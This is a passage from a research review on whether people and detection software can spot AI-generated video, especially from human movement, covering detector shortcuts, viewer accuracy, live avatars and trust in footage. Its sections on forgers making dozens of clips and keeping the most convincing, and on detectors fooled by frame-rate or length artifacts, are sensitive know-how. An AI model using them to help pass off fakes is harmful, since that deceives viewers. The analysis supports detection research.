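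HumanScore also doesn't assess objects. A skeleton would not show, for example, that the juice level stays the same in one of Shi and colleagues' generated clips. Physics-IQ, the collection of filmed physical events they used in their eye-tracking experiments, tests whether a generator can predict how such an event turns out.

People can see at least some of what HumanScore measures. Researchers in AI and biomechanics gave about 1,200 responses, each comparing two clips of the same movement from different generators on one aspect of the movement. Their ranking of the generators agreed almost perfectly with HumanScore's. Yet Fang and colleagues say their method can detect violations "imperceptible to the human eye". Both can be true, because each generator took part in roughly 185 comparisons, and an average of that many unsure judgments can rank generators well even if a single viewer often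 guesses. The researchers also knew which aspect to judge and had a second clip for comparison.

How good a generator's videos look is a poor guide to how smoothly the people in them move. Fang and colleagues compared their results with three appearance scores from VBench, a widely used set of tests for video generators. Joint range and self-collision together had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with those scores, while speed and smoothness had 0.19 to 0.35.

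### Convincing dancers, wrong dances

The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes a simpler test by two news organisations, The Markup and CalMatters. Journalists asked Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 for nine dances each, including the Macarena, a folklórico dance from Jalisco and a popular TikTok routine. Someone danced in 35 of the 36 clips, but none showed the requested dance. Step-by-step instructions didn't help.

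A video that shows the wrong dance fails to follow instructions, but its movement may still be physically possible. Emily Clarke, a member of the Cahuilla Band of Indians, said that none of the clips came close to her people's bird dance. The choreographer Emma Andre called Veo's attempt at an exercise from the Horton technique "staggeringly lifelike", although it did not contain the requested movement. Viewers who know the dance can use the wrong steps as a context cue, but most audiences wouldn't notice them.

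Physical faults were less common. In 11 of the 36 clips (31%), reviewers found problems with the dancer's movement or appearance, such as a head that turned on a different axis from the body, limbs that melted and formed again, or clothes that changed. With so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 47%, and the count includes faults that had nothing to do with movement. One reviewer judged each clip, with a second helping when needed. The Markup used each generator's first attempt, whereas a forger could discard bad clips and try again.

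### Detectors built on movement

If generated movement still contains errors, a detector should be able to use them. Bohacek and Farid (2024), in *Human Action CLIPs*, first planned to recover 3D bodies from video and look for impossible movement, but could not do so reliably across different poses or when something hid part of the body. HumanScore avoids much of this difficulty because it calls for one unobstructed person in a plain room.

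They turned instead to CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared mathematical space, so that a photo of a dancer lies near the words "a person dancing". Their dataset, DeepAction, contains 3,100 clips of 100 everyday actions made with seven generators, and 100 real clips of the same actions. Their program converted each frame into a position in that space, classified it as real or fake, and labeled the clip by majority vote. The simplest version was 97% accurate on clips not used in training.

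Despite its title, *Detecting AI-Generated Human Motion* describes a method that does not use movement, so shuffling the frames would not change the result. The program also correctly flagged 97.1% of 100 generated clips that contained no people. Its accuracy fell to 72.8% when Bohacek and Farid shrank the test clips to a quarter of their original resolution, and to 51.0% at a tenth. A dance remains recognisable in a small picture, so the program was probably relying on fine detail. On webcam recordings of people talking, some of them face-swapped or lip-synced, it classified nearly everything as fake.

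He, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPhys*, do measure movement. Their detector takes 48 frames spread evenly over a clip and follows many small points from frame to frame using optical flow, a method of estimating where each patch of the picture has gone. For each point's path, it calculates three things:

- how sharply the path bends
- how much the direction changes from one step to the next
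- the jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes

It summarises these over stretches of 8, 12 and 24 frames, giving 504 numbers per clip, and a classifier then classifies each clip using only those numbers.

On the GenBuster++ test collection, the detector correctly classified 84.2% of real clips and 72.8% of generated ones, an average of 78.5% and a d′ of about 1.6. Using any one of the three quantities alone gave about 74% accuracy, so all three contribute but overlap a good deal. A classifier that adds up the 504 numbers with fixed weights reached only 65.8%. As with the facial dots that Murphy and colleagues studied, there seems to be no simple rule such as "generated movement is jerkier".

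He and colleagues also trained the detector on clips from a single generator, Open-Sora, and tested it on clips from others. Its AUC, which would be 0.50 for random guessing, was 0.99 for older systems such as AnimateDiff but only 0.60 for Alibaba's Wan 2.1.

### What "too regular" means

A third approach is to look for movement that is too even. *MTOR* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes eight frames from each clip and uses a video model to turn each one into a list of numbers describing its content. It then calculates how similar each frame's list is to the next frame's, where 1 means a perfect match, which gives seven similarities per clip.

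Two hypothetical clips show the mayor in the flood. In the first, a camera records her as she wades, stumbles, recovers and turns round. In the second, a generator produces footage of her wading.

| | Similarity of each frame to the next | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed | 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.96, 0.99, 0.91, 0.98 | 0.957 | 0.035 |
| Generated | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.979 | 0.006 |

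Generated clips change less from frame to frame than real ones, and the amount of change hardly varies. Wang, Shen and colleagues call this pattern temporal over-regularity. They found it in whole frames, in small regions of the picture and in comparisons of each frame with the rest of the clip. Using six measures of the pattern, they told generated clips from real ones with an average accuracy of 84.2% across five collections, covering 46 generator versions, many from 2023 and 2024. Adding information about each clip's appearance and content raised accuracy to 90.2%. *Training-free Detection of Text-to-video Generations via Over-coherence* (2026) describes a detector based on a similar idea.

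Movement can be too regular without being physically wrong. The second clip breaks no law of motion, and a calm person on an empty street would produce similar measurements. A viewer would have no reason to object to any moment of it. The pattern shows up only as a tendency across many clips, and software collects that kind of evidence more easily than people do.

### What the detectors may have learned instead

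The two clips above might differ for reasons unrelated to how well a generator imitates movement. In *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection*, Michels, Jorissen and Michiels (2026) tested four leading motion-based detectors and found that much of their success came from how researchers had prepared and sampled the clips. In the usual test collections, generated videos also contain less movement than real ones. On a collection without that difference, all four detectors fell to nearly chance.

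The clearest example is a detector called ReStraV, which examines 24 frames from two seconds of video. If a clip runs below 12 frames per second, some of those frames are repeats, and at 8 frames per second, eight of them are. In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that the real clips in GenVidBench, a large test collection, ran at 30 frames per second, while most of the generators they could use for this comparison ran at 8 to 10. Only generated clips contained repeats, and Michels and colleagues showed that a single measure of repetition does nearly as well as ReStraV. When Cakiroglu and colleagues converted every clip to 8 frames per second and a common format, ReStraV's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60.

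The way a video file is encoded can reveal whether a clip is generated, without anyone looking at the picture. Video compression stores some frames whole and others as changes from their neighbours, and labels each frame by type. In GenVidBench, counting these labels separated real from generated clips with an AUC of 0.999. *Real Data Lies*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a similar problem with picture quality, which differs so consistently between real and generated training clips that detectors learn to classify clips by quality.

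Clip length could affect both of the movement-based methods above. In all four collections that Cakiroglu and colleagues examined, the real clips were longer than the generated ones. One of the four is GenVideo, and *MTOR* takes its real test clips from the same source. Eight frames spread over a four-second clip are about half a second apart, but over a 12-second clip they are about a second and a half apart, so neighbouring frames will look less alike in the longer clip whether or not a camera recorded it. *MotionPhys* also spreads a fixed number of frames over each clip. Doubling the time between frames makes the calculated jerk of the same smooth movement about eight times as large, because jerk depends on the cube of the interval. These calculations don't prove that the detectors relied on length, but ruling that out would require clips of equal length.

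If a generator's people really do move less than filmed people, detectors can use that difference for as long as it lasts. But it doesn't show that the generated movement is physically impossible, and it stops being useful when the real footage is calm. *D3* (2025), which describes a detector based only on change over time, lists completely static videos among its weak points. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) also reports weak results for low-motion footage. With the threshold set to catch 90% of generated clips, its detector flagged 26% of the authentic ones in a collection called DAVIS. At those rates, if one video in a hundred were generated, only about 3% of the detector's warnings would be right.

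False alarms also depend on where the genuine footage comes from. Cakiroglu and colleagues set several detectors to flag 5% of the real clips in the detectors' home collection, then tested them on real clips from elsewhere. ReStraV, trained on one collection, flagged 90% of the real videos in another, which its distributors had reduced to 3 frames per second. Resetting the threshold on footage from the new source brought false alarms back to about 5%, but ReStraV then caught only 22% of generated clips, down from 39%. Detectors that look for traces in the pixels held up better. Michels and colleagues found that one based on frequencies (fine repeating patterns in the picture) performed well on every collection they tried.

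### Software and people fail on different clips

Shykula and colleagues ran nine published detectors on DF26, the collection of public speakers, without retraining them. Two of the detectors, DFD-FCG and PwTF-DVD, analyse changes over time. They had the highest AUCs of the nine on the older fakes in CelebDF++, at 0.943 and 0.923, but their AUCs fell to 0.498 and 0.631 on DF26. The AUCs of the detectors that judge single frames also fell, from 0.756–0.899 to 0.440–0.697.

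This collapse does not show that generated speakers move correctly, because all nine detectors had learned from FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, and had never seen a fully generated person in training. Shykula and colleagues retrained one of them, GenD-PE, on podium speeches from HunyuanVideo's image-to-video model. It then reached an AUC of at least 0.931 on Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, none of which it had trained on. Training it on LTX 2.3's clips instead made it slightly worse on average than before. However, GenD-PE judges single frames, and Shykula and colleagues did not retrain either of the detectors that analyse change over time. It is still unknown whether DF26 contains errors of movement that a properly trained detector could use.

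The scores for individual generators differ greatly. The last column averages all nine detectors.

| Clips | DFD-FCG (over time) | PwTF-DVD (over time) | GenD-PE (single frames) | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0, from text | 0.205 | 0.345 | 0.665 | 0.375 |
| Veo 3.1, from text | 0.296 | 0.267 | 0.766 | 0.405 |
| Wan 2.2, from text | 0.584 | 0.929 | 0.586 | 0.514 |
| Wan 2.2, from a picture | 0.613 | 0.877 | 0.661 | 0.672 |
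| LTX 2.3, from a picture | 0.611 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 0.720 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from text | 0.765 | 0.567 | 0.827 | 0.744 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rate real clips as more suspicious than generated ones. DFD-FCG did so in about four out of five pairs of real and Grok clips, yet people caught Grok's clips more often than any other generator's. People caught LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips least often, hardly more often than they suspected real footage, but those clips were on average the second easiest of the ten sets for detectors. Across the ten sets, the rank correlation between the human hit rate and the detectors' average is about −0.6. Ten sets are too few to establish that clips that are harder for people are easier for detectors, but there is no sign that the same clips are difficult for both.

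Shykula and colleagues conclude that people cannot see the traces detectors use in the LTX clips. Those traces may not be in the movement, either. Of the three detectors they cite for this point, GenD-PE and DFD-HR judge single frames. The third, PwTF-DVD, analyses how individual pixels change over time, but it could respond to a flicker too faint to see in a clip where the speaker's nods and gestures look normal. The open-source clips are also much more heavily compressed than the real ones, which could help a detector regardless of how the speaker moves.

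## How fast motion cues are fading, and whether training helps

Direct measurements suggest that generated people move more correctly than they used to. On Fang and colleagues' scale, CogVideoX-5B, an open model from 2024, scored 21 points below real video, while ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 Pro fast, from 2025, scored less than 4 points below. If viewers rely on movement, they should be getting worse at catching fakes. Putting the human tests in order of the generators they used would check this.

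| Generators include | Test | Clips show | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Detection Challenge programs (2019–20) | Groh and colleagues, recruits | altered faces | 57% | 25% | 0.85 |
| Veo 3 (mid-2025) | Sarfraz and colleagues | film, history, nature | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Sora 2 (autumn 2025) | *Sure Enough to Share?* | everyday scenes | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.64 |
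| Veo 3.1 (around the end of 2025) | Shi and colleagues, first experiment | physical events, stock footage | 64% | 31% | 0.85 |
| Gen-4.5 image-to-video (January 2026) | Runway | stock footage | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |
| Seedance 2.0 (early 2026) | Crisis-video study | wars, disasters | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 |
| LTX 2.3 (March 2026) | Shykula and colleagues | people speaking | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |

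Scores from different years are hard to compare because the tests asked the same question but had little else in common. Viewers scored no worse in 2026 than in 2020, and the highest score came from one of the newest sets of clips. But Groh and colleagues' fakes changed only a face, whereas the crisis clips needed an invented flood or fire. Runway kept the first clip its model made, while Sarfraz and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Differences between the real clips account for most of the spread in d′ among the tests of fully generated video. Any of these differences could easily affect scores more than a year of progress in video generation.

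A trend line through the detection scores for Google's Veo would be misleading. Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers had a d′ of 0.18 for Veo 3. For the newer Veo 3.1, d′ was 0.64 among Shykula and colleagues' viewers and 0.85 among Shi and colleagues'. Veo almost certainly did not become easier to spot. The later viewers saw videos of other subjects, and the Veo 3 score rests on six clips that designers had picked. The dates are also unclear, since Shykula and colleagues date Veo 3.1 to January 2026, but the researchers who tested ASMR videos had already used a fast version of it in 2025.

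A fairer comparison keeps the viewers the same. The seven generators Shykula and colleagues tested came out between July 2025 and March 2026, and for their text-to-video clips the rank correlation between release date and hit rate is about 0.04, essentially none. But with only seven generators over eight months, a slow decline could easily go undetected. The same volunteers caught only 47.6% of the face swaps from Celeb-DF v2, a collection from 2020. With the false alarm rate for that part of the test, this gives a d′ of 0.63, practically the same as for Veo 3.1. A face swap from 2020 can be as hard to catch as a recent fully generated clip because a camera recorded nearly everything in it.

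### The trend in still images

The trend over time is clearer for still images. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. Early Midjourney dates from 2022, so viewers lost most of their advantage over guessing in about three years.

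For a viewer with no bias towards either answer, d′ is 2z(accuracy), so 71% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 and 54% to about 0.2. All seven video tests in the table fall between those two d′ values. This conversion assumes that the percentages include answers on real photographs. If 54% is only the share of generated images that people flagged, we can't tell whether it is close to chance, as Das describes it, without knowing how many real photographs they also flagged.

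Results from separate tests of still images are as hard to compare as those from the video tests. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, more than 12,500 people playing an online quiz gave about 287,000 answers and were right 62% of the time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people were right 54% of the time on Midjourney pictures chosen by the researchers. The gap may have more to do with the choice of pictures than with the viewers or the age of the generators.

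Every frame of a video is a still picture, so the errors that used to give away AI images should disappear from video as well. CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) cites an expert who says that old signs such as distorted fingers and unnatural eyes have largely gone. But a video generator also has to get the changes between frames right, which gives viewers a second source of evidence and should delay the decline in their ability to spot fakes.

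The history of generated faces suggests that motion cues won't fade from all kinds of video at once. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study, viewers were at chance on stills from StyleGAN2, a portrait generator from 2020. Yet people could spot most images from the general-purpose Midjourney, which came out two years later. Portraits are a narrow subject that a generator can master early. Video seems to be following the same pattern, since LTX's clips of people speaking fooled viewers far more often than its crisis scenes did. The crisis reviewers had far more practice, so the true gap is probably smaller, but its direction fits the history of portraits.

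### Do better generators fool more people?

Shykula and colleagues list a public preference rating for each of their generators, which they took in August 2026 from a leaderboard by the company Artificial Analysis. People compare two clips, and each choice moves the ratings of the two generators, much as a game moves the ratings of two chess players. On the usual scale, the chance that people prefer generator A to generator B is

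P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R is the rating. The 205 points between the top and bottom generators below mean that people would prefer the top one about 76% of the time.

| Generator | Released | Preference rating | Text-to-video clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Jan 2026 | 1,221 | 76.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | Jan 2026 | 1,213 | 47.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | Feb 2026 | 1,212 | 58.5% |
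| Wan 2.6 | Dec 2025 | 1,185 | 75.2% |
| LTX 2.3 | Mar 2026 | 1,120 | 45.4% |
| Wan 2.2 | Jul 2025 | 1,106 | 52.1% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Nov 2025 | 1,016 | 42.7% |

In the table, better-liked generators tended to be easier to spot, with a rank correlation of +0.68 between rating and detection rate. Seven unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation that strong, in one direction or the other, roughly one time in ten. So this isn't good evidence that popular generators are easier to catch, but it does count against the simple rule that they are harder. Using the 33.6% detection rate for Wan 2.2's image-to-video clips would make the contrast look sharper, but its rating of 1,106 is for text-to-video, so the matching detection rate is 52.1%.

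People may prefer a clip without finding it more believable, because the sharpness, liveliness or drama that appeals to them can also make it look less like ordinary footage. Runway's participants called 42% of polished stock clips fake. The rating also covers all kinds of prompts, whereas these viewers saw only people talking, which gives a strong generator little chance to stand out.

On harder scenes, the crisis reviewers caught fakes from commercial generators less often than fakes from open-source ones, which is closer to what most people would expect. Generator quality may therefore matter most when the movement is demanding, but the same viewers would have to judge both easier and harder scenes to confirm this.

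### How visible errors disappear

Developers can train generators to avoid the flaws that people notice, and Fu and colleagues collected annotations of such flaws partly for this purpose. A developer would train a scoring model to predict where annotators would mark a flaw, use it to grade many clips from the generator, and then adjust the generator to make clips like the high-scoring ones more likely.

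Training of this kind removes the errors that annotators notice and does little to fix the others. If annotators mostly watch faces, as viewers of animation do, lip movements would improve long before sliding feet. Over time, we would expect clips that look clean to people but still contain traces that software can find. LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips fit that description, although the mismatch could have other causes.

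The method could also make generated people move less. Annotators find few flaws to mark in a person who stands still, so a scoring model trained on those marks might reward stillness. Fu and colleagues dropped nearly still clips partly because people sometimes couldn't tell that the clips were generated. Less movement could therefore lower detection rates even if generated people walked no more realistically.

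Deceivers have a cheaper method, which is to make many clips and post the best one. In the crisis-video study, 1,080 of 16,038 generated clips fooled all three of their first reviewers, about one in fifteen. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of getting at least one such clip in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.067)ⁿ

which reaches 65% at 15 attempts and 95% at 43. Attempts at one scene are not really independent, because a scene that defeats a generator once will probably defeat it again. But the cost is low. According to Shykula and colleagues, one high-end Nvidia chip makes a five-second clip in about 3 minutes with LTX 2.3 and 33 minutes with Wan 2.2. Forty-three attempts would take a little over two hours with the first and about a day with the second.

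The forger also has to recognise the most convincing clip, but asking a few friends for their honest opinions would be enough. New reviewers accepted crisis clips that had passed this kind of screening as real slightly more often than genuine footage, even though d′ for the full set was 1.01. In that study, choosing the clip therefore had more effect on how convincing the fakes were than any difference between generators.

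Selection also affects how well people detect generated still images. Groh (2025) collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people on 450 generated images and 149 real ones. Accuracy depended on whether humans had curated the images, how complex the scene was, what kinds of flaw the image had and how long people saw it. Average detection rates for unselected clips therefore understate the threat from a determined forger, and laboratory viewers with unlimited replays have an advantage over people scrolling past.

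### Movement that may stay difficult

Long takes should remain hard to fake for longest, because every extra second is another chance for an error. But a forger can avoid them by cutting between short shots, as news editors and film-makers do. To catch such fakes, viewers would have to treat the lack of a long take as suspicious, and they would then wrongly suspect much genuine footage.

Contact between people is difficult for a different reason. The generator has to make two bodies respond to each other, often while one partly hides the other. Viewers in Hoyet and colleagues' animation experiment were fairly strict about the timing of contact. HumanScore tests only one person at a time, so recent generators' high scores aren't evidence that those generators can handle a wrestling match or a crowded evacuation.

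Athletic movement combines fast limb motion, jumps and landings. Viewers in *Sure Enough to Share?* did better on a category that included sports and dancing than on environmental scenes. This advantage may not last, because people accept a jump of the wrong height if it is roughly consistent with gravity, and a generator only has to be that accurate to fool them.

The three kinds of movement also help viewers spot a fake only if the fake needs to include them. A fake video of the mayor announcing a dam failure can be convincing without any of them, because the mayor can sit behind a desk.

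### Live calls

Until recently, live calls seemed to protect callers because the deceiver can't choose the best take and the other person can ask unexpected questions. In its *Griffin* announcement of 1 October 2026, Tavus, a San Francisco company that makes video avatars, reported that 48% of people who spoke to its new model for one minute thought they had talked to a human. Earlier systems, including the company's own, had reached at most 2%. Tavus says the participants did not know what they were talking to.

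The sample was small. 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports 26 out of 54 people (48%), compared with 2.4% for the previous system. The margin of error on the 48% runs from about 35% to 61%. The earlier group was probably a different size, because no whole number of people out of 54 gives 2.4%. Still, chance can't explain a jump from about 2% to 48%.

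Tavus describes this as passing a video version of the Turing test. The 48% alone doesn't show that people can't tell the difference, because we also need to know how often callers accept a real human as human. If one in ten doubted a real person, the avatar's d′ would be about 1.3, which is far from indistinguishable. If a quarter did, as with genuine clips in several tests above, d′ would be about 0.7.

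The earlier system's failure is more revealing about movement. It used Phoenix-4.5, a program for generating lifelike faces and gestures that Tavus had released three weeks before, but almost nobody mistook it for a person. The face was probably good enough already, and something in the conversation gave the system away.

One likely cause is how the older system divided the work. One program transcribed the caller's speech, another wrote a reply, and others turned the reply into a voice and a face, so nothing could react until the caller had finished. People nod, frown and start to interrupt while someone else is talking. NVIDIA's *VideoFDB*, a benchmark with 237 clips from real video calls, found that such chains of programs yield the turn properly but can't insert nonverbal cues while the other person speaks. Griffin processes the caller's audio and video continuously and decides what to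 do several times during the conversation. According to 张, Griffin's score for generated behaviour on *VideoFDB* came close to the human reference, and the main remaining gap was its slower responses.

Nodding at the right moment can only be tested in a live conversation, and this cue seems to have lost much of its value in a single product release. Delay could be the next cue to weaken, while handling objects may remain useful for longer. At a 2026 conference, Sidney Primas, the founder of the avatar company LemonSlice, listed convincing object interactions and microexpressions among the things an avatar needs beyond a realistic face (AI Engineer, 2026). Asking a caller to pick up a cup and drink from it is therefore a better test than asking them to smile. It would not expose a real person using a live face swap, because their hand really is holding the cup.

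### Teaching people what to look for

A list of tips is the easiest form of training, but it has a poor record. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting fakes*, gave written advice from the MIT Media Lab to some of their 391 participants and none to the others. Everyone then judged 20 ten-second clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, knowing that half were fake. Accuracy averaged 61% and did not differ between the two groups. If the groups were about equal in size, the study would probably have detected a true gain of four percentage points.

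This was a second attempt. In 2023, two members of the same team had recruited people through Reddit and found 61% accuracy with the tips and 60% without. They worried that participants had shared advice in the discussion thread, which would have helped the control group too. Holmes and colleagues recruited students and professional contacts instead and got the same result.

Afterwards, people who had read the tips more often mentioned skin texture and facial movement, while the others more often mentioned gut feeling and body language. Neither kind of movement helps much with a face swap, because the body language is real and Murphy and colleagues' viewers scored 50.5% when they could see only facial movement. The tips seem to have moved people from one weak movement cue to another.

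A second experiment by Holmes and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 people who had received no tips. They were right 65% of the time and looked mainly at the eyes and mouth. Their gaze did not differ between fake and real clips, or between right and wrong answers. Holmes and colleagues suggest directing people to the boundary of the face and to mismatches between face and body, where a swap is more likely to show.

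Training with feedback looks more promising. Holmes and colleagues cite two studies, from 2018 and 2024, in which telling people whether they were right improved detection of still images. They cite another in which walking people through examples one-to-one improved detection of video. Practice without instruction seems to do little. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* improved only slightly over repeated attempts, and Groh and colleagues' recruits were more suspicious by the end of their 20 clips but no more accurate.

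*Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an Australian National University study, published in June 2026, that taught people to recognise generated faces by six characteristics. Participants reached "near-perfect accuracy", though only "in some cases". *What happens when AI detectors fail?* (Pal, 2026) likewise reports that structured training and pattern recognition can improve people's performance dramatically. These gains are far larger than any list of tips has produced for video. But the faces were still images, which people can study for as long as they like. A trained viewer has less time to check six characteristics on a moving, speaking, partly hidden face in a compressed clip.

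### Whether the gains last and transfer

A learned sign is useful only while generators keep producing it. Feedback training on still images has already run into this problem. Holmes and colleagues note that a 2019 study using higher-quality images did not find the benefit reported in earlier work. Training on the six characteristics may also stop helping, unless they reflect something that is hard for developers to correct. Publishing them also gives developers a list of things to fix.

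Detection software also has trouble with unfamiliar generators, even though it can learn from far more examples than people can. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the detector GenD-PE on clips from HunyuanVideo, it improved on three of the four commercial generators, but its AUC on the fourth, Kling 3.0, stayed at about 0.70. Training on Wan 2.2 instead left its average AUC almost unchanged. People may generalise differently, but there is no reason to assume that practice on one company's clips prepares them for another's.

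How long any benefit lasts is even less certain. Holmes and colleagues tested people right after the tips and found no gain, so they could not measure how long one lasts. If other training does work at first, a useful experiment would retest people some months later on clips from generators that did not exist when they trained. It would also need enough real clips to show whether trained viewers had become better at telling real from synthetic video or just more likely to call any clip synthetic.

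Animation research offers some hope for training people to spot movement errors. In Harrison and colleagues' study, observers were about four times as sensitive to a change in an arm's length under the most favourable conditions as under distracting ones. People can therefore become very sensitive to a movement error, but this result depended on observers knowing which error to expect. Advice about where to look has a similar limitation, because a viewer who doesn't know how a clip was made can't tell which advice applies. The edge of the face is a sensible place to check for a face swap, but a fully generated speaker has no join there.

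## What this means for trust in video evidence

When fakes are rare, most of the clips that viewers call fake are real. Lewis and colleagues used a formula to show this for altered faces, and the same is true of fully generated video. In Shykula and colleagues' test of fully generated speakers, volunteers called 52.6% of the fakes and 24.0% of the real clips fake. If 100 of 10,000 clips were fake, viewers with those rates would flag about 53 of the fakes and 2,376 of the real clips, so only about 2% of the flagged clips would be fake.

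The table repeats the calculation for other shares. The last column assumes a much better viewer, who correctly identifies 90% of real clips and 90% of fakes.

| Share of clips that are fake | Of clips called fake, share that are fake | Of clips called real, share that are fake | Of clips the better viewer calls fake, share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 6% | 50% |
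| 1 in 2 | 69% | 38% | 90% |

When fakes are rare, even the better viewer is usually wrong when calling a clip fake. When half the clips are fake, the footage that viewers accept as real is a bigger worry, because more than a third of it would be synthetic.

Viewers who expect few fakes could call a clip fake only when they are very sure, but the benefit would be limited. With the volunteers' sensitivity (a d′ of 0.77), a viewer strict enough to flag only 1% of real clips would catch about 6% of the fakes. If one clip in 100 were fake, about 6% of the clips this viewer flagged would be fake.

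Nobody knows what share of the videos people see are fake. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports an estimate by Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forgery, that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. That figure covers more than video, and the share surely differs between a feed of war clips and a family's group chat. At the volunteers' rates of correctly and wrongly calling clips fake, such a call is more likely right than wrong only if the clip had more than a 31% chance of being fake before anyone watched it. Evidence for a chance that high has to come from outside the picture, such as who posted the clip and what it is supposed to show.

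### Doubt about genuine footage

Synthetic video can also make people doubt real footage. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, tested this with 100 people. One group first watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos, while the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched only videos made by people. The group that had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about the authenticity of the later videos, less confidence in their own judgement and a weaker sense of social connection.

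Some of that doubt is reasonable, since people who have just seen convincing AI videos have reason to think the next one might be synthetic too. The later videos were all real, so the experiment can't show whether the extra suspicion would have helped people catch fakes.

Warnings about deepfakes seem to make people doubt real videos without helping them much to spot fakes. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warning people did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos, but did make them more likely to believe that real political videos were fake. In signal-detection terms, the warning changed viewers' response bias but not their sensitivity.

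*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people doubt a video before any warning. In each of three online experiments in 2023, about 350 Americans watched a presenter explain how viruses work and only afterwards answered whether someone had digitally altered the video. In the third experiment, some people saw the original recording, and others saw a version with a synthetic face that copied the presenter's own movements, a cloned voice, or both.

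| Version | "Altered" | "Don't know" | "Not altered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 14% | 39% | 47% |
| Cloned voice | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Synthetic face | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Both | 54% | 28% | 18% |

Few people called the genuine recording altered, but fewer than half said it was unaltered. Results were similar in the other two experiments, where 14% and 10% called unaltered video altered and about half said it was not. The question itself may have caused some of the doubt, because people are seldom asked whether a video has been altered when nothing is wrong with it.

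Technical faults also raised suspicion. When Wegmann and colleagues delayed the sound by one second, 41% of viewers said the video had been altered. They were technically right, but a bad connection can cause the same delay in a genuine video call.

More than half of viewers said the version with a synthetic face and voice had been altered, but viewers still rated the credibility of its message at 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.18 for the original. The presenter's message was accurate and uncontroversial, so people may have believed it for reasons unrelated to the video. In all three experiments, people who suspected an alteration tended to find the message less credible (correlations of −0.25 to −0.40). Suspicion may lower trust, or people who doubt a message may look for something wrong with the video.

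A larger and more recent study found that people dismissed genuine video more readily. Legal Theory Blog summarizes it in *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The researchers asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Participants did no better than guessing on images and audio, and worse on video and text. They accepted too many synthetic images and audio clips as genuine, and dismissed too much genuine video as fabricated. Legal training gave no advantage, and people were most confident about the kind of material they judged worst.

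Scoring below chance does not mean that people consistently mistake real video for fake and fake for real. If the 28 items were split evenly, only seven were videos, so two or three polished real clips and a few convincing fakes could push the score below 50%. The larger tests of generated video used many more clips, and viewers in each showed some ability to tell real from fake. The lean towards "fake" is more interesting, because Köbis and colleagues' viewers in 2021 leaned strongly towards "real". People may have become more suspicious, but the two studies differ too much to show a trend.

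### The liar's dividend

If people doubt genuine footage, someone caught on camera can benefit by calling it fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals and then of a politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won the politician some support when people had only read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective when they had seen video.

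That is the best evidence that people still trust video, but the experiments predate tools that can generate convincing scenes from a sentence. A politician can now more plausibly dismiss a clip as fake, and repeating the experiments might well show that this tactic now works.

Some people have already dismissed real images of war as AI-generated. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed roughly 150 or more people, most of them children. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, fresh graves. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, report that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled it AI-generated, and that later checks confirmed it was authentic. Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026) reports that President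 Trump, whose forces had carried out the strike, also suggested that images of the destruction were AI-generated.

The research group Forensic Architecture and the broadcaster Sky News analysed the attack and found that a second wave of missiles hit the area while families and rescuers were there. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture said that footage of the second wave shows the profile of a Tomahawk, a missile that, among the countries in the war, only the United States has. The denial was a single remark, but answering it took months of work on many recordings.

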